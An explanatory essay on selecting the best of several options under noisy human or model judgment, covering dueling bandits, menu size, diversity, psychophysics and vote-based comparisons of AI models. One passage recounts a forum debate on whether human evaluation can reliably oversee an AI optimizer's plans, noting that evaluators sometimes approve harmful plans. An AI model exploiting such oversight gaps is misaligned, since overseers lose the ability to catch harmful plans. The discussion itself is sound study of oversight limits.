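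The sum relies on two assumptions about how win rates relate to each other. An option's edge over another is the amount by which its win rate against that option exceeds one half. If A is better than B and B is better than C, strong stochastic transitivity means that A's edge over C is at least as large as the larger of A's edge over B and B's edge over C. The stochastic triangle inequality means that A's edge over C is no larger than those two edges added together. Thurstone's simplest case and the Bradley–Terry model satisfy both assumptions. Without any restrictions on the win rates, finding the best of k options takes on the order of k² comparisons.

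The guarantee still takes many comparisons, even for a small grid of pictures. For eight options, an ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the method allows up to about 5,100 comparisons per pair in the first round, although it stops much sooner when a pair is clearly unequal. Bounds of this type describe how the number of comparisons grows with k, and they are more useful to a company that collects millions of clicks than to one person choosing among four pictures.

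*Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (2015) uses another model, in which the judge is always right about gaps above a threshold and may go either way on smaller ones. Small mistakes can then add up. Suppose the threshold is 5 points and the selector sees pictures worth 70, 66, 62 and 58 in that order. Each new picture is within 5 points of the current favourite and may replace it, so the selector can end with the worst picture without making a mistake larger than 4 points. With eight options, a selector who keeps a running favourite can end up to seven thresholds below the best, and one who runs a knockout tournament can end up to three below. The paper gives a method that uses a number of comparisons proportional to the number of options, k, and ends within log log k thresholds of the best. For 65,536 options that is four thresholds, while a plain knockout could end sixteen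 below.

In "dueling bandit" problems, a learner chooses which pairs of options to compare and sees only which one won. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) assumes only that one option, the Condorcet winner, beats every other more than half the time. An earlier bound on the number of comparisons adds up log(1/δ) / edge² over the winner's rivals, where δ is the allowed probability of error and the edge is how far the winner's win rate exceeds 50%. One close rival can therefore dominate the total. If the winner, A, beats B 51% of the time, B's term is about 30,000 at a 5% error. But if a third option, C, beats B 90% of the time, the learner can rule B out by comparing it with C, and the corresponding term is about 19.

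The new method looks for such opponents, and the number of comparisons it needs includes both finding them and confirming the results. Its bounds match the lower limit up to logarithmic factors. It saves comparisons only when B loses more heavily to C than to the overall winner, which strong stochastic transitivity rules out. When a selector's judgments follow a single scale of quality, the older bound is already close to the best possible.

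### When asking again doesn't help

Every count of repeats above assumes that each new comparison has an independent error. That assumption fails when one person repeats a comparison in one sitting, because the selector remembers the previous answer, looks at the same screen in the same mood, and is likely to overlook the same flaw again.

Suppose half the variance of the noise is redrawn for each comparison and half stays fixed for the whole session. With noise of 10 points and a 10-point gap, a single comparison is right 76% of the time. Averaging unlimited repeats raises that only to 84%, whereas with independent errors the rate would approach 100%. The eight-picture knockout would therefore miss its 95% target no matter how many times the selector repeated each comparison.

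Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, study the extreme case, in which repeating a comparison always gives the same answer. More information about an option can then come only from comparing it with different rivals, and the model assumes that errors on different pairs are independent. Perfect sorting is impossible in this case. When each pair has a fixed chance below one quarter of being compared wrongly, their method places each of the k options within a distance of its true rank that grows like log k, and they prove that no method can reliably do better.

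Even that may fail for a person. If the selector has misread picture A, the misreading counts against A in all seven of its pairings. When impressions stay fixed for the whole session, k − 1 comparisons are enough to find the option that already seems best. The selection gain is then spread × r × e(k), as before, and more comparisons don't increase it. Waiting a day or asking someone else may bring in new errors that can average out with the old ones, but any shared bias remains.

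### Can human judgment supply 33 bits?

A forum discussion about AI safety considered how much selection human evaluation can provide when only a tiny fraction of an AI system's proposed plans might be good. One commenter argued that it hardly matters whether that fraction is 1% or 0.00000001%, because anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can combine that ability with an optimizer to find the good ones. The commenter noted that the difference is only 7 versus 33 bits of selection.

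A second commenter asked how this would work if evaluating a plan meant thinking about its consequences for ten hours. The first commenter replied that one could train a neural network to imitate the person's judgments, then use reinforcement learning to produce plans that the network rates highly, and guessed that existing techniques could supply 33 bits. The second objected that seeing even one good plan would require evaluating 100 million of them, or about 100,000 years of work. The correct figure is about 11 million years, because a fraction of 0.00000001% is one in ten billion and each plan takes ten hours to evaluate.

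The reply was that people can rank bad plans, so the system can learn from the less bad ones and move toward better ones. This answers the objection about sampling. Finding one good plan among ten billion random draws takes billions of evaluations, but 33 successive choices between two candidates could supply the same 33 bits if each choice halved the remaining possibilities. The second commenter agreed that rankings help, but doubted that they would yield 33 bits in any reasonable time at ten hours per evaluation. The second commenter also suspected that the bad plans have a systematic cause, which selection would not remove. By the end, the first commenter thought the task required far more than 33 bits, and gave even odds that it required between 1,000 and 100,000.

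A third participant pointed out that evaluators sometimes approve harmful plans. If they do so once in 128 cases, a single check supplies at most 7 bits. The first commenter answered that double-checking and combining several sources of information would supply more, and the third replied that the checks are not independent. The same concern applies to the trained network, because a network that learns to imitate a person's judgments will also learn that person's consistent errors.

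## How many options to show and how varied to make them, in theory

According to the selection-gain formula, a selector whose noise stays constant gains a little from every extra option, so a system that followed the formula would show as many options as it could generate. But the formula leaves out the effort of looking at the options. When that effort is counted, there is a best number to show.

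### A price on every option

Suppose the selector counts the effort of looking at each picture as 1 point of quality. The spread and the noise are both 10 points, as before. A second picture adds 4.0 points to the expected gain, a third adds 2.0 and a fourth adds 1.3. A fifth adds only 0.9, less than the effort of looking at it, so the selector should stop at four. Looking at sixteen would add 12.5 points for 15 points of extra effort, which is worse than taking the first picture.

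The best number depends on the price of looking and on how well the selector judges.

| Price of looking at one option | Best number, noise twice the spread | Best number, noise equal to spread | Best number, perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 points | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.2 points | 11 | 16 | 22 |

A noisier selector should look at fewer options, because noise reduces the gain from each option but not the effort of looking at it. Being slightly off the best number matters little. If each picture subtracts 1 point and the noise equals the spread in quality, any number from three to six comes within about a third of a point of the best result.

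In models published by George Stigler in 1961 and by John Hauser and Birger Wernerfelt in 1990, considering another option takes time or effort. This is one explanation of why shoppers seriously consider only a few products.

In this calculation, a selector who sees sixteen pictures when four would be best loses nothing, since they can look at four and ignore the rest. By contrast, *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) models a chooser who must spend effort to inspect each option and who follows a robust search rule, meaning one that still works when they know little about what the options are worth. Adding options makes this chooser less willing to start looking at all, provided the new options take at least as much effort to inspect as the easiest existing one. As the menu grows, the chance that they choose anything rises at first and then falls.

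### A fixed amount of time

A selector may have a fixed amount of time to divide among the options instead of paying for each one. Suppose they have ten minutes, and spending one minute on a picture leaves noise equal to the spread. If extra time works like averaging independent glances, the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the time per picture. Dividing the ten minutes evenly among k pictures then gives a noise variance of 0.1k times the spread squared.

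| Options (k) | Time for each | Noise, in spreads | Judgment accuracy (r) | Selection gain, in spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 min | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2.5 min | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 75 s | 0.89 | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| 14 | 43 s | 1.18 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| 32 | 19 s | 1.79 | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 9 s | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.86 |

The gain peaks at 13 or 14 options, beyond which extra pictures no longer make up for the lost accuracy. Any number from 8 to 25 gives at least 95% of the maximum gain. Showing too few options is worse here than showing too many, since showing four loses about a fifth of the maximum gain and showing 32 loses less than a tenth.

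Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote (2022) analysed the general problem in *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models*. They combine the available time, the noise and the spread into one number, capacity, which is 10 in the example above. When capacity is far below 1, it is best to divide the time evenly among exactly five options, whatever the distribution of quality. When capacity is large, the best number of options grows more slowly than capacity does. In the normal model, a selector with one minute instead of ten does best by looking at six pictures, which gives a gain of 0.48 spreads. With 100 minutes, the best number is about fifty and the gain is 1.84 spreads.

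These numbers assume that a longer look removes noise at a steady rate. If the selector makes some errors that more time won't fix, extra time per picture helps less and the best number of options rises. With ten minutes and a fixed error whose variance is half that of quality, the best number goes from 13 to 16, and the maximum gain falls from 1.10 to 1.00.

The selector in this model also decides how to divide their time before looking at any options. Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote found that an even division is best under that condition, but a person with a grid of pictures can glance at all of them, drop the bad ones and spend the remaining time on the rest. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, designed an algorithm that allocates a limited number of human judgments in this way, using ratings early to separate good items from bad and comparisons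 later to order the good ones. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a system that asks users to compare pairs of AI responses so they don't have to scan the whole pool, which becomes impractical as the pool grows. The best number of options to show someone who selects in stages is probably higher than the table suggests.

### Variety as a hedge against not knowing

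When a system doesn't know what the person wants, it can show different kinds of options. Suppose a request for a lighthouse poster doesn't say whether the person wants a photograph or a painting, and a picture in the wrong style is worth nothing to them. The values of pictures in the right style follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 points, so many are mediocre and a few are excellent. The person always recognises the best picture and keeps only that one, so a set with *a* pictures in the right style is worth 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*) points on average.

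If the system is 70% sure that the person wants a photograph, four photographs give an expected 0.7 × 20.8, or 14.6 points. Replacing one with a painting raises this to 0.7 × 18.3 + 0.3 × 10, or 15.8 points, because the painting adds 10 points if the person wants a painting, while a fourth photograph adds only 2.5 if they want a photograph.

| Set of four | System 50% sure of "photograph" | 70% sure | 95% sure |
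|---|---|---|---|
| 4 photographs | 10.4 | 14.6 | 19.8 |
| 3 photographs, 1 painting | 14.2 | 15.8 | 17.9 |
| 2 photographs, 2 paintings | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

At 95% confidence, each painting mostly takes the place of a useful photograph. In this model, the first painting improves a set of k options only if the system's confidence is below k/(k + 1), which is 67% for two options, 80% for four and 91% for ten. Larger sets can therefore benefit from variety even when the system is more confident.

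Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) present the model in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* and apply it to a viewer who watches romance films 70% of the time and action films 30%. They show that when the viewer will watch only one film, the best long list is about 70% romance and 30% action. The list should contain only romance if the viewer will watch everything on it, because each romance film has a higher expected value than an action film and no film makes another redundant.

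The best mix also depends on how much another option of the same kind can add. For long lists and the same 70/30 odds, the best mix is about 60/40 if film values are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, because a few films already come close to the maximum. If values have a heavy tail (a Pareto distribution with exponent 2), it is about 84/16, since another romance film might be far better than all the others. Peng and colleagues also consider films that either succeed or fail. If half of all romance films would please a romance fan but only a tenth of action films would please an action fan, a long list should be mostly action, even though the viewer is less likely to want it. A few romance films are almost certain to include one that would please a romance fan, so the other places are better used for action films, which are less likely to succeed.

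A list doesn't need variety when one option suits every taste. In an example from *DUM* (2014), a paper on recommendation, the best list for a viewer who may want action or comedy has one film of each genre. But if the highest-rated film belongs to both genres, the best list is that film alone.

Uncertainty about quality favours risky options in a similar way. *Hitting the High Notes* (Mehta, Nadav and colleagues, 2020) compares ten candidates who always score 1.1 with ten who each have a 10% chance of scoring 10 and otherwise score 0. The best of the risky ten scores more than 6.5 on average. This advantage depends on recognising the best one, because a random pick from the risky group averages 1.0, slightly less than a safe candidate.

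A varied set therefore depends more on the selector's judgment. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) values a set by the expected utility of the option the user picks from it, given uncertainty about the user's preferences. If the user never errs, this value has diminishing returns, as selection gain does, and a system that builds the set greedily, one option at a time, can reach at least 63% of the best possible value. A user who sometimes errs may pick an option that the system added to suit different preferences.

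Variety also complicates selection gain as a measure of human influence. When the system is 95% sure the person wants a photograph, swapping one of four photographs for a painting lowers the expected value of the chosen poster from 19.8 to 17.9 points and the average value of the set from 9.5 to 7.25. Selection gain, the difference between the two, rises from 10.3 to 10.7, so the person appears to contribute more even though they end up with a worse poster on average.

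### Saying more or looking at more

A person can also reduce the system's uncertainty by describing what they want. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, model the choice between a more precise request and a longer menu for users of an AI shopping assistant. They represent each product, and each user's ideal product, as a point on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, where the dimensions stand for the features that matter to users. A product's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's ideal, so a perfect match is worth 1, an unrelated product is worth 0, and no product is better than another for everyone.

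The interaction has three steps:

1. The user sends a message, which is a noisy version of their ideal. Greater precision brings it closer to the ideal but costs more, in proportion to how much the assistant learns from it.
2. The assistant uses Bayes' rule to work out what the user may want, then draws n recommendations independently.
3. The user picks the best of the n and pays a search cost of λ × log n, where λ is the price of searching.

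The best precision and menu size maximise the value of the chosen product minus both costs. The paper solves for them when the number of features, d, is large and both prices shrink in proportion to 1/d. The best menu size then grows exponentially with d, as exp(αd), where α depends on the prices. The paper's explanation is that if the user leaves several features open and each has a few plausible levels, the assistant needs an option for every combination.

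They report that a realistic case, with 15 features, an α of 0.15 and plausible costs, gives a menu of 15 options. But their formula gives about 9 options at that α, and it needs an α of about 0.18 to give 15. The result is also very sensitive to the search cost. For a user who says nothing, the formula gives 36 options when the search cost is 1/15 and 4 when it is 2/15.

How much users should describe what they want and how much they should search depends on how the assistant draws its recommendations. In posterior sampling, the assistant draws from its belief about what the user wants, as a generative model would by default. The paper finds a hybrid regime under this method, in which the user gives a partial description and the assistant returns several options. Once communicating takes more than a certain amount of effort, the user should say nothing and only search. That threshold is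 below the effort of searching, because random draws lose some of the information in the message. If the message has an alignment of 0.6 with the user's ideal, a product that matches the message exactly is worth about 0.6, but a single draw from the assistant's belief is worth about 0.36.

The other method, tilted sampling, moves the recommendations closer to the message by an amount that depends on the message's precision and the menu's length. With the best tilt, the hybrid regime disappears for large d, so the user should either only communicate or only search, whichever takes less effort per unit of information. Tilting never gives a worse result in this limit, and it generally calls for shorter menus.

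With few features, it can be best to show a single recommendation, because the number of options must be a whole number. Going from one recommendation to two adds λ × log 2 of evaluation effort, which isn't worthwhile if communication takes little enough effort. The paper's example is a long research report, which takes so much effort to evaluate that the user should write a careful request and receive a single report.

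The logarithmic search cost favors long menus. Going from 50 options to 100 adds no more search cost than going from one to two, whereas a person who reads every option would have about fifty times as much extra reading. According to the paper, if the search cost were proportional to n, the cost per option would have to fall exponentially with d to keep menus of this size worthwhile.

The model also assumes that the user always finds the best item on the menu. A user with noisy judgment would gain less from each extra option but spend just as much effort searching, so a more precise message and a shorter menu should suit them better. The case for both would be stronger if their judgment got worse as the menu got longer, as in the ten-minute example.

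### When the system and the selector both make mistakes

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, study an algorithm that ranks n items and shows its top k to a person, who picks one. Both the algorithm and the person rank imperfectly, and rankings with more pairs in the wrong order are less likely. If the two are equally accurate and make independent errors, showing two items always makes the person more likely to pick the best one than either would be alone.

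The improvement can be small. If the person and the algorithm can each rank three items correctly 48% of the time, each picks the best item 67% of the time alone. When the algorithm shows its top two and the person chooses between them, they pick the best item 69% of the time.

A person with much weaker judgment than the algorithm makes the result worse. If the algorithm's accuracy setting doubles, it picks the best item 87% of the time alone, but only 73% of the time when the person chooses from its shortlist. A person can, however, benefit from the shortlist of an algorithm that is moderately less accurate than they are. As AI systems improve at ranking their own outputs, having a person pick from the top few may therefore lower the chance of ending with the best one, unless the person knows something about their own wishes that the system doesn't.

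The benefit also depends on the person and the algorithm making independent errors. Donahue and colleagues prove that if people take the algorithm's order as the truth and only add their own noise to it, the pair always does worse than the algorithm alone, no matter how many items the algorithm shows. In the example with three items and equal accuracy, the success rate falls from 67% to 55%. In simulations with five items, the pair can still do better than either alone when the algorithm's order influences the person only slightly or the shortlist is short.

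## Perception experiments on options that are nearly alike

Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have measured how small a difference people can detect, at first with weights, lights and tones. Their method also works for posters and chatbot answers, although the results are harder to interpret.

### From weights to quality

An experimenter hands a person two weights and asks which is heavier. Psychologists call this method forced choice because the person can't answer "equal" or "not sure". The experimenter repeats the question many times for each of several differences in weight and plots how often the person is right. Someone who feels no difference still guesses right half the time, so the curve starts at 50% and climbs toward 100% as the difference grows. The just-noticeable difference is the difference in weight at which the person is right 75% of the time.

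Weber's law describes how the smallest difference people can notice grows with magnitude. Thurstone, in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, states that pairs of magnitudes people tell apart equally often have the same ratio. If someone distinguishes 100 grams from 104 grams 75% of the time, the law predicts that they will distinguish 1,000 grams from 1,040 grams just as often. Gustav Fechner, whose 1860 work founded this research, assumed that every just-noticeable difference feels equally large. According to *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019), he tried to build a scale of sensation by adding these differences together.

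A poster's quality can't be measured in a physical unit such as grams. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives the excellence of handwriting and freehand drawing as examples of qualities for which a physical scale is hard to define. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment doesn't need a physical scale because it uses only how often people choose one thing over another. This leaves no outside standard for a correct answer, so "right 75% of the time" becomes "chosen 75% of the time", and any bias people share becomes part of the scale.

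Researchers can check whether the choices are consistent with one another. *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods* applied the law to handwriting specimens and used the internal consistency of the data to support the result.

In Thurstone's simplest case, the chance of picking the better of two options is Φ(gap / (√2 × noise)), where noise is the noise in one judgment. The just-noticeable difference, the gap at which a selector is right 75% of the time, is about 0.95 times that noise, because Φ reaches 0.75 at 0.674, and 0.674 × √2 is about 0.95. A selector whose noise is 10 points therefore has a just-noticeable difference of about 9.5 points. With a gap half that size they are right 63% of the time, and with one twice that size, 91%.

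Thurstone's *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* describes the ideal setting for the law of comparative judgment as one observer who judges every pair several hundred times. Researchers usually pool judgments from many people who judge each pair a few times instead. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) uses one normal distribution to model both a person's inconsistency and the differences between people. If 75% of pooled votes go to picture A, each person may choose A three times in four, or three quarters of the people may choose A every time. Selector noise is as large as the formula implies only in the first case, because the split in the second comes from differences in taste.

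Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk also distinguish seeing a difference from seeing which option is better. For example, anyone can tell a blurred copy of an image from a grainy one, yet the two may seem equally far from the original. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore call the quality gap that produces a 75% preference a just-objectionable difference. *Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026) uses this unit for video, where observers choose which of two versions looks closer to a reference. Lighthouse posters with obviously different compositions can likewise be less than one unit apart in quality.

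### What votes on AI outputs show

Comparisons of AI outputs usually yield win rates, which the same formula converts into just-noticeable differences. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined how many votes it takes to show that people prefer one generative model to another. Each voter sees one response from each model to the same prompt and picks one or declares a tie. Lee discarded the ties and defined the preference margin as the amount by which the winner's share of the remaining votes exceeds one half, so a 60–40 split has a margin of 0.10.

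To detect a margin 90% of the time with a standard 5% significance test, a researcher needs roughly

number of votes ≈ 2.63 / margin²

That gives 42 votes at one just-noticeable difference. A 60–40 split, which corresponds to 0.38 of a just-noticeable difference, takes 263 votes. A 55–45 split (0.19) takes about 1,050, and a 51–49 split (0.04) takes about 26,000. The test needs more votes than it takes to settle a pair by majority because it must also rule out that the two models are equal.

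Lee applied the formula to four collections of human votes. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users write their own prompts and vote on answers from two models. MT-Bench uses a fixed set of prompts. Pick-a-Pic covers generated images, and BigCodeArena covers code that voters can run before they choose. In the table, a margin of 0.10 or less counts as near-even.

| Votes | What Lee compared | Near-even share | Median margin among near-even cases | Votes needed at that margin |
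|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 pairs of models | 18% | 0.072 | 510 |
| MT-Bench | 15 pairs of models | 20% | 0.037 | 1,900 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 5,016 combinations of a prompt and a pair of models | 14% | 0.045 | 1,300 |
| BigCodeArena | 66 pairs of models | 41% | 0.049 | 1,100 |

The last column applies the formula to the rounded margins. Lee gives somewhat higher numbers for images (about 1,600) and code (about 1,364), which do not follow from the margins in the same paper.

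Only a minority of the comparisons in the data have small margins, although most do according to the abstract. In Chatbot Arena the median margin is 0.32, so the winner of a typical pair takes 82% of the votes, a gap of about 1.4 just-noticeable differences. At that margin, 26 votes are enough to detect the preference. Lee suggests that clear contests attract more votes and so are more likely to enter the sample. Chatbot Arena has only six near-even pairs. Both chat datasets come from a 2023 publication, so they describe models that developers have since replaced. The code votes, released in 2025, are the most recent and contain the most near-even pairs, even though voters could check whether the programs ran.

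### Near-even splits and ties

Two models can split votes almost evenly even when their answers differ noticeably. In Chatbot Arena, over 99.9% of the prompts for a given pair of models have a single vote. So a 55–45 result could come from a tiny advantage on every prompt, or from a model that wins 80% of the votes on half the prompts and 30% on the other half. If the advantage is tiny on every prompt, a user who saw both answers would be close to guessing. In the other case, the two answers would usually differ by about one just-noticeable difference, and the user could gain a good deal by choosing.

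Lee estimates that win rates vary about 1.5 times as much between prompts in Chatbot Arena as in MT-Bench, and says MT-Bench's fixed prompts make preferences easier to detect. The Chatbot Arena part of the estimate is weak because each prompt has only one vote. Every prompt's win rate is therefore either 0% or 100%, so the calculation can't separate differences between prompts from the noise of individual voters.

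The image data are closer to what a selector faces, because Lee could count several votes on each pair of models for the same prompt. But some combinations of prompt and model pair had as few as ten votes. With ten votes, a true 75–25 split looks near-even 22% of the time, and a true even split looks clearly unequal 34% of the time, so the 14% in the table is a rough figure.

Ties are more direct evidence of whether people see a winner. In Chatbot Arena, the median tie rate was 11.4% among well-sampled pairs and 21.1% among near-even pairs. Voters seem to find closely matched models harder to separate, but they still named a winner almost four times in five. Naming a winner doesn't prove that they perceived a real difference, since noise can also produce a preference. Counting each tie as half a vote for each model shrinks the margins further, so leaving ties out makes people look more discerning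 than they are.

Thurstone prefers experiments without a tie option, and so do Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, who say that ties complicate the analysis. Forcing a choice can also reveal information that a tie would hide. The clearest demonstration is in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, where a language model judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. It gave two comparable answers the same score 66.5% of the time, while the reference labels tied on only 16.1% of pairs.

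The same judge then compared 7,000 pairs directly, and its rate of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. On 3,662 pairs, its scores had tied although the reference labels favoured one answer. When it compared those pairs directly, it nearly always chose an answer, and it agreed with the labels 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66% on the smallest gaps to 94% on the largest, the pattern that Thurstone's model predicts.

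The advantage of comparing over scoring was less reliable with more options. In small tests with four answers per prompt, GPT-5 achieved 80% of a perfect judge's gain when it scored the answers and 69% when it compared every pair, and a smaller judge also did worse with comparisons. These results are for language models. For people, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk cite research in which comparisons were generally more sensitive than ratings, so someone who gives two drafts the same score out of ten may well be able to say which is better.

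### Which ties are expensive

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* gives an example in which four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first. A judge that gives all four the same top score picks at random and gets 0.74 on average, so the selection gain is zero instead of 0.16.

Almost all of this loss comes from failing to separate the 0.90 answer from the other three. A judge who recognised it would lose nothing, even if they couldn't tell the others apart. If the 0.90 answer were missing from the set, even a perfect judge would gain only 0.01 over a random pick. A tie causes a loss only when it puts the best answer level with a worse one. This can happen at a gap far above the just-noticeable difference if the judge sorts answers too coarsely. In the benchmark, the judge's top-scoring answer shared its score with at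 least one other on about 99% of prompts.

### Several samples from one model

A grid of four pictures normally comes from one model and one prompt, so the pictures differ only through random sampling. The vote collections compare different models, whose answers also differ because the models have different abilities and tendencies.

If these two sources contribute equally to the variance in quality, and answers from different models have a spread of 10 points, then answers from a single model have a spread of 7.1. A person whose judgment has 10 points of noise and who picks from four answers gains 7.3 points on average when the answers come from different models, and 4.2 when they all come from one. The gain falls by more than the spread does because similar answers are also harder to judge.

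The random draws can still have a large effect on comparisons. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compared a language model with compressed versions of itself. When two versions used the same random draws, a language-model judge declared more ties. For one compressed version, the number of ties rose by 24%, 11% and 15% against the three versions nearly identical to it. Part of the difference the judge had found between models therefore came from the random draws, which also cause the differences among one model's own samples.

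How much those samples differ in quality depends on the task. A model that solves a maths problem half the time gives some right answers and some worthless ones. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* found that, on a set of maths problems with 32 candidate answers each, differences between answers to the same problem accounted for 70% of the variance in correctness. For open-ended chat prompts, differences between answers to the same prompt accounted for only 19% of the variance in quality.

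The paper also reports a pilot with four answers from one model on each of 24 prompts. The judge recovered 2.2% of a perfect judge's gain, compared with 21.0% in the main benchmark. This is weak evidence that one model's samples are harder to choose among, because the pilot used a different judge and three of the four answers in the main benchmark also came from that model, one of them under different instructions.

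### When a gap too small to see still matters

When a selector can't see the difference between two options, it largely doesn't matter which one they pick, as long as it is a single choice that only has to please them. The average loss on a pair is the gap between the options multiplied by the chance of picking the worse one. With a noise of 10 points, the average loss is 0.5 points for a 1-point gap and 1.4 points for a 3.6-point gap. The loss peaks at 2.4 points when the gap is 10.6 points, slightly more than one just-noticeable difference, and falls for larger gaps because the selector rarely picks the worse option.

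The reply also weakens the case for offering the choice at all, because the person's gain from choosing is then too small to justify the time it takes.

Small gaps add up when a person makes many choices that build on each other. Suppose someone refines a poster over fifty rounds, each time picking between two variations 3.6 points apart, and every improvement carries over to the next round. A perfect judge would end up 90 points ahead of someone picking at random. A judge with a noise of 10 would end up only 18 points ahead, even though no single mistake was noticeable.

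Small differences also add up across people. One version of a medical chatbot might give dangerous advice in 2% of conversations and another in 1%. A developer who tries each version a few times would probably see no difference, but over a million conversations the worse version would give dangerous advice 10,000 more times. Detecting a gap like this takes the large samples in Lee's formula or a direct count of the errors.

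In other cases the gap is large but the selector can't see it. Two programs can behave identically on the screen while one of them exposes users' passwords. After full consideration, the selector would judge them far apart, but votes from people who only watched them run would place them at the same point on Thurstone's scale. Looking longer at the screen won't reveal the difference, but a security test might.

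A difference that seems negligible to the person choosing may also matter to someone else. An editor choosing among four AI-written summaries of an election debate may find them equally clear and accurate and not notice that three lean slightly toward one candidate. The chance that every reader gets a summary that leans is then three in four, the same as if the system had sent one out at random.

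## Repeated judgments of AI outputs by the same person and by different people

Pooled votes combine each person's inconsistency with lasting differences in taste between people. To separate the two, researchers show the same pair of outputs again. Showing it to the same person a few days later measures self-agreement, and showing it to someone else measures agreement between judges.

### How researchers score agreement

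Percent agreement is the share of pairs on which two judgments name the same winner. Two people who pick at random between two options agree half the time, so 70% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Chance-corrected scores rescale the figure so that 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

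Suppose Ana and Ben each compare the same 100 pairs of drafts. Ana prefers the left draft in 60 pairs and Ben in 70. Both prefer the left draft in 50 pairs and the right draft in 20, so they agree on 70. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick left 60% × 70% = 42% of the time and right 40% × 30% = 12% of the time, so they would agree 54% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from how often each judge picks each side, is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

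Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more judges, who needn't be the same people for every pair, and pools all their choices into a single set of rates. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be calculated when some judgments are missing, and on a rating scale it can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one.

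If each judge is equally likely to pick either option, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 2 × agreement − 1. When one option nearly always wins, chance agreement is much higher. Two judges who each favour the same system's draft 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.17.

### The same person, three days later

Few studies have asked people to judge the same AI outputs twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both, but only one drew on stored notes about the participant, such as their preferences and recent events. Participants rated the pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

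Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer on 51 pairs (68.0%). This included 34 of the 46 pairs where their first preference had been strong (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 where it had been slight (58.6%).

With 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, and the uncertainty is larger still because only ten people made them. The figure for slight preferences is consistent with chance. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance, although it is in the direction predicted by Thurstone's model, in which a judge reverses small perceived differences more often than large ones.

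Two features of the design affect the 68.0% agreement rate in opposite directions. Before anyone judged the answers, a language model sorted each participant's 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences that the stored notes could explain. People would probably repeat their judgments less often on ordinary samples from one model, which tend to be more alike. But all 75 first judgments named a winner, and a later verdict of "about the same" counted as a change. If 8 of the 24 changes were to "about the same", and a forced choice would have split them evenly, agreement would have been 73%.

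Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, an existing dataset of people's scores for AI answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person gave the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. Those gaps averaged 35 points, and the largest was 90. One person gave a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 89 and then 15 to a correct explanation of whether one can bury a geocache.

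These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers kept only scores that were far apart. Ghafouri and colleagues also report two conflicting rates of inconsistency for PRISM. Their main table gives 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 19.9%, while a robustness check with the same similarity threshold gives 24,138 out of 43,933, or 54.9%. Neither rate measures how often people contradicted themselves, because the researchers matched scores by the similarity of the prompts, and someone may reasonably score two different answers to one prompt differently. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers.

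Scores can also change without changing the choice, since a generous mood can raise every answer's score equally. The repeated comparisons are therefore better evidence for estimating selection gain than the PRISM scores, even though there are only 75 of them.

### Different people, the same outputs

Agreement between different judges is much better documented than the consistency of a single judge. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare long AI-written research reports. For each of 5,651 questions, three experts read two reports and chose the better one overall.

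Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. With chance agreement at about 50%, Fleiss' kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.428, which counts as "moderate" under a common convention from 1977. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. With three judges and two options, that implies 71.9% agreement between two experts, slightly more than the 71.4% above. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts, which corresponds to agreement from about 75% down to 67%.

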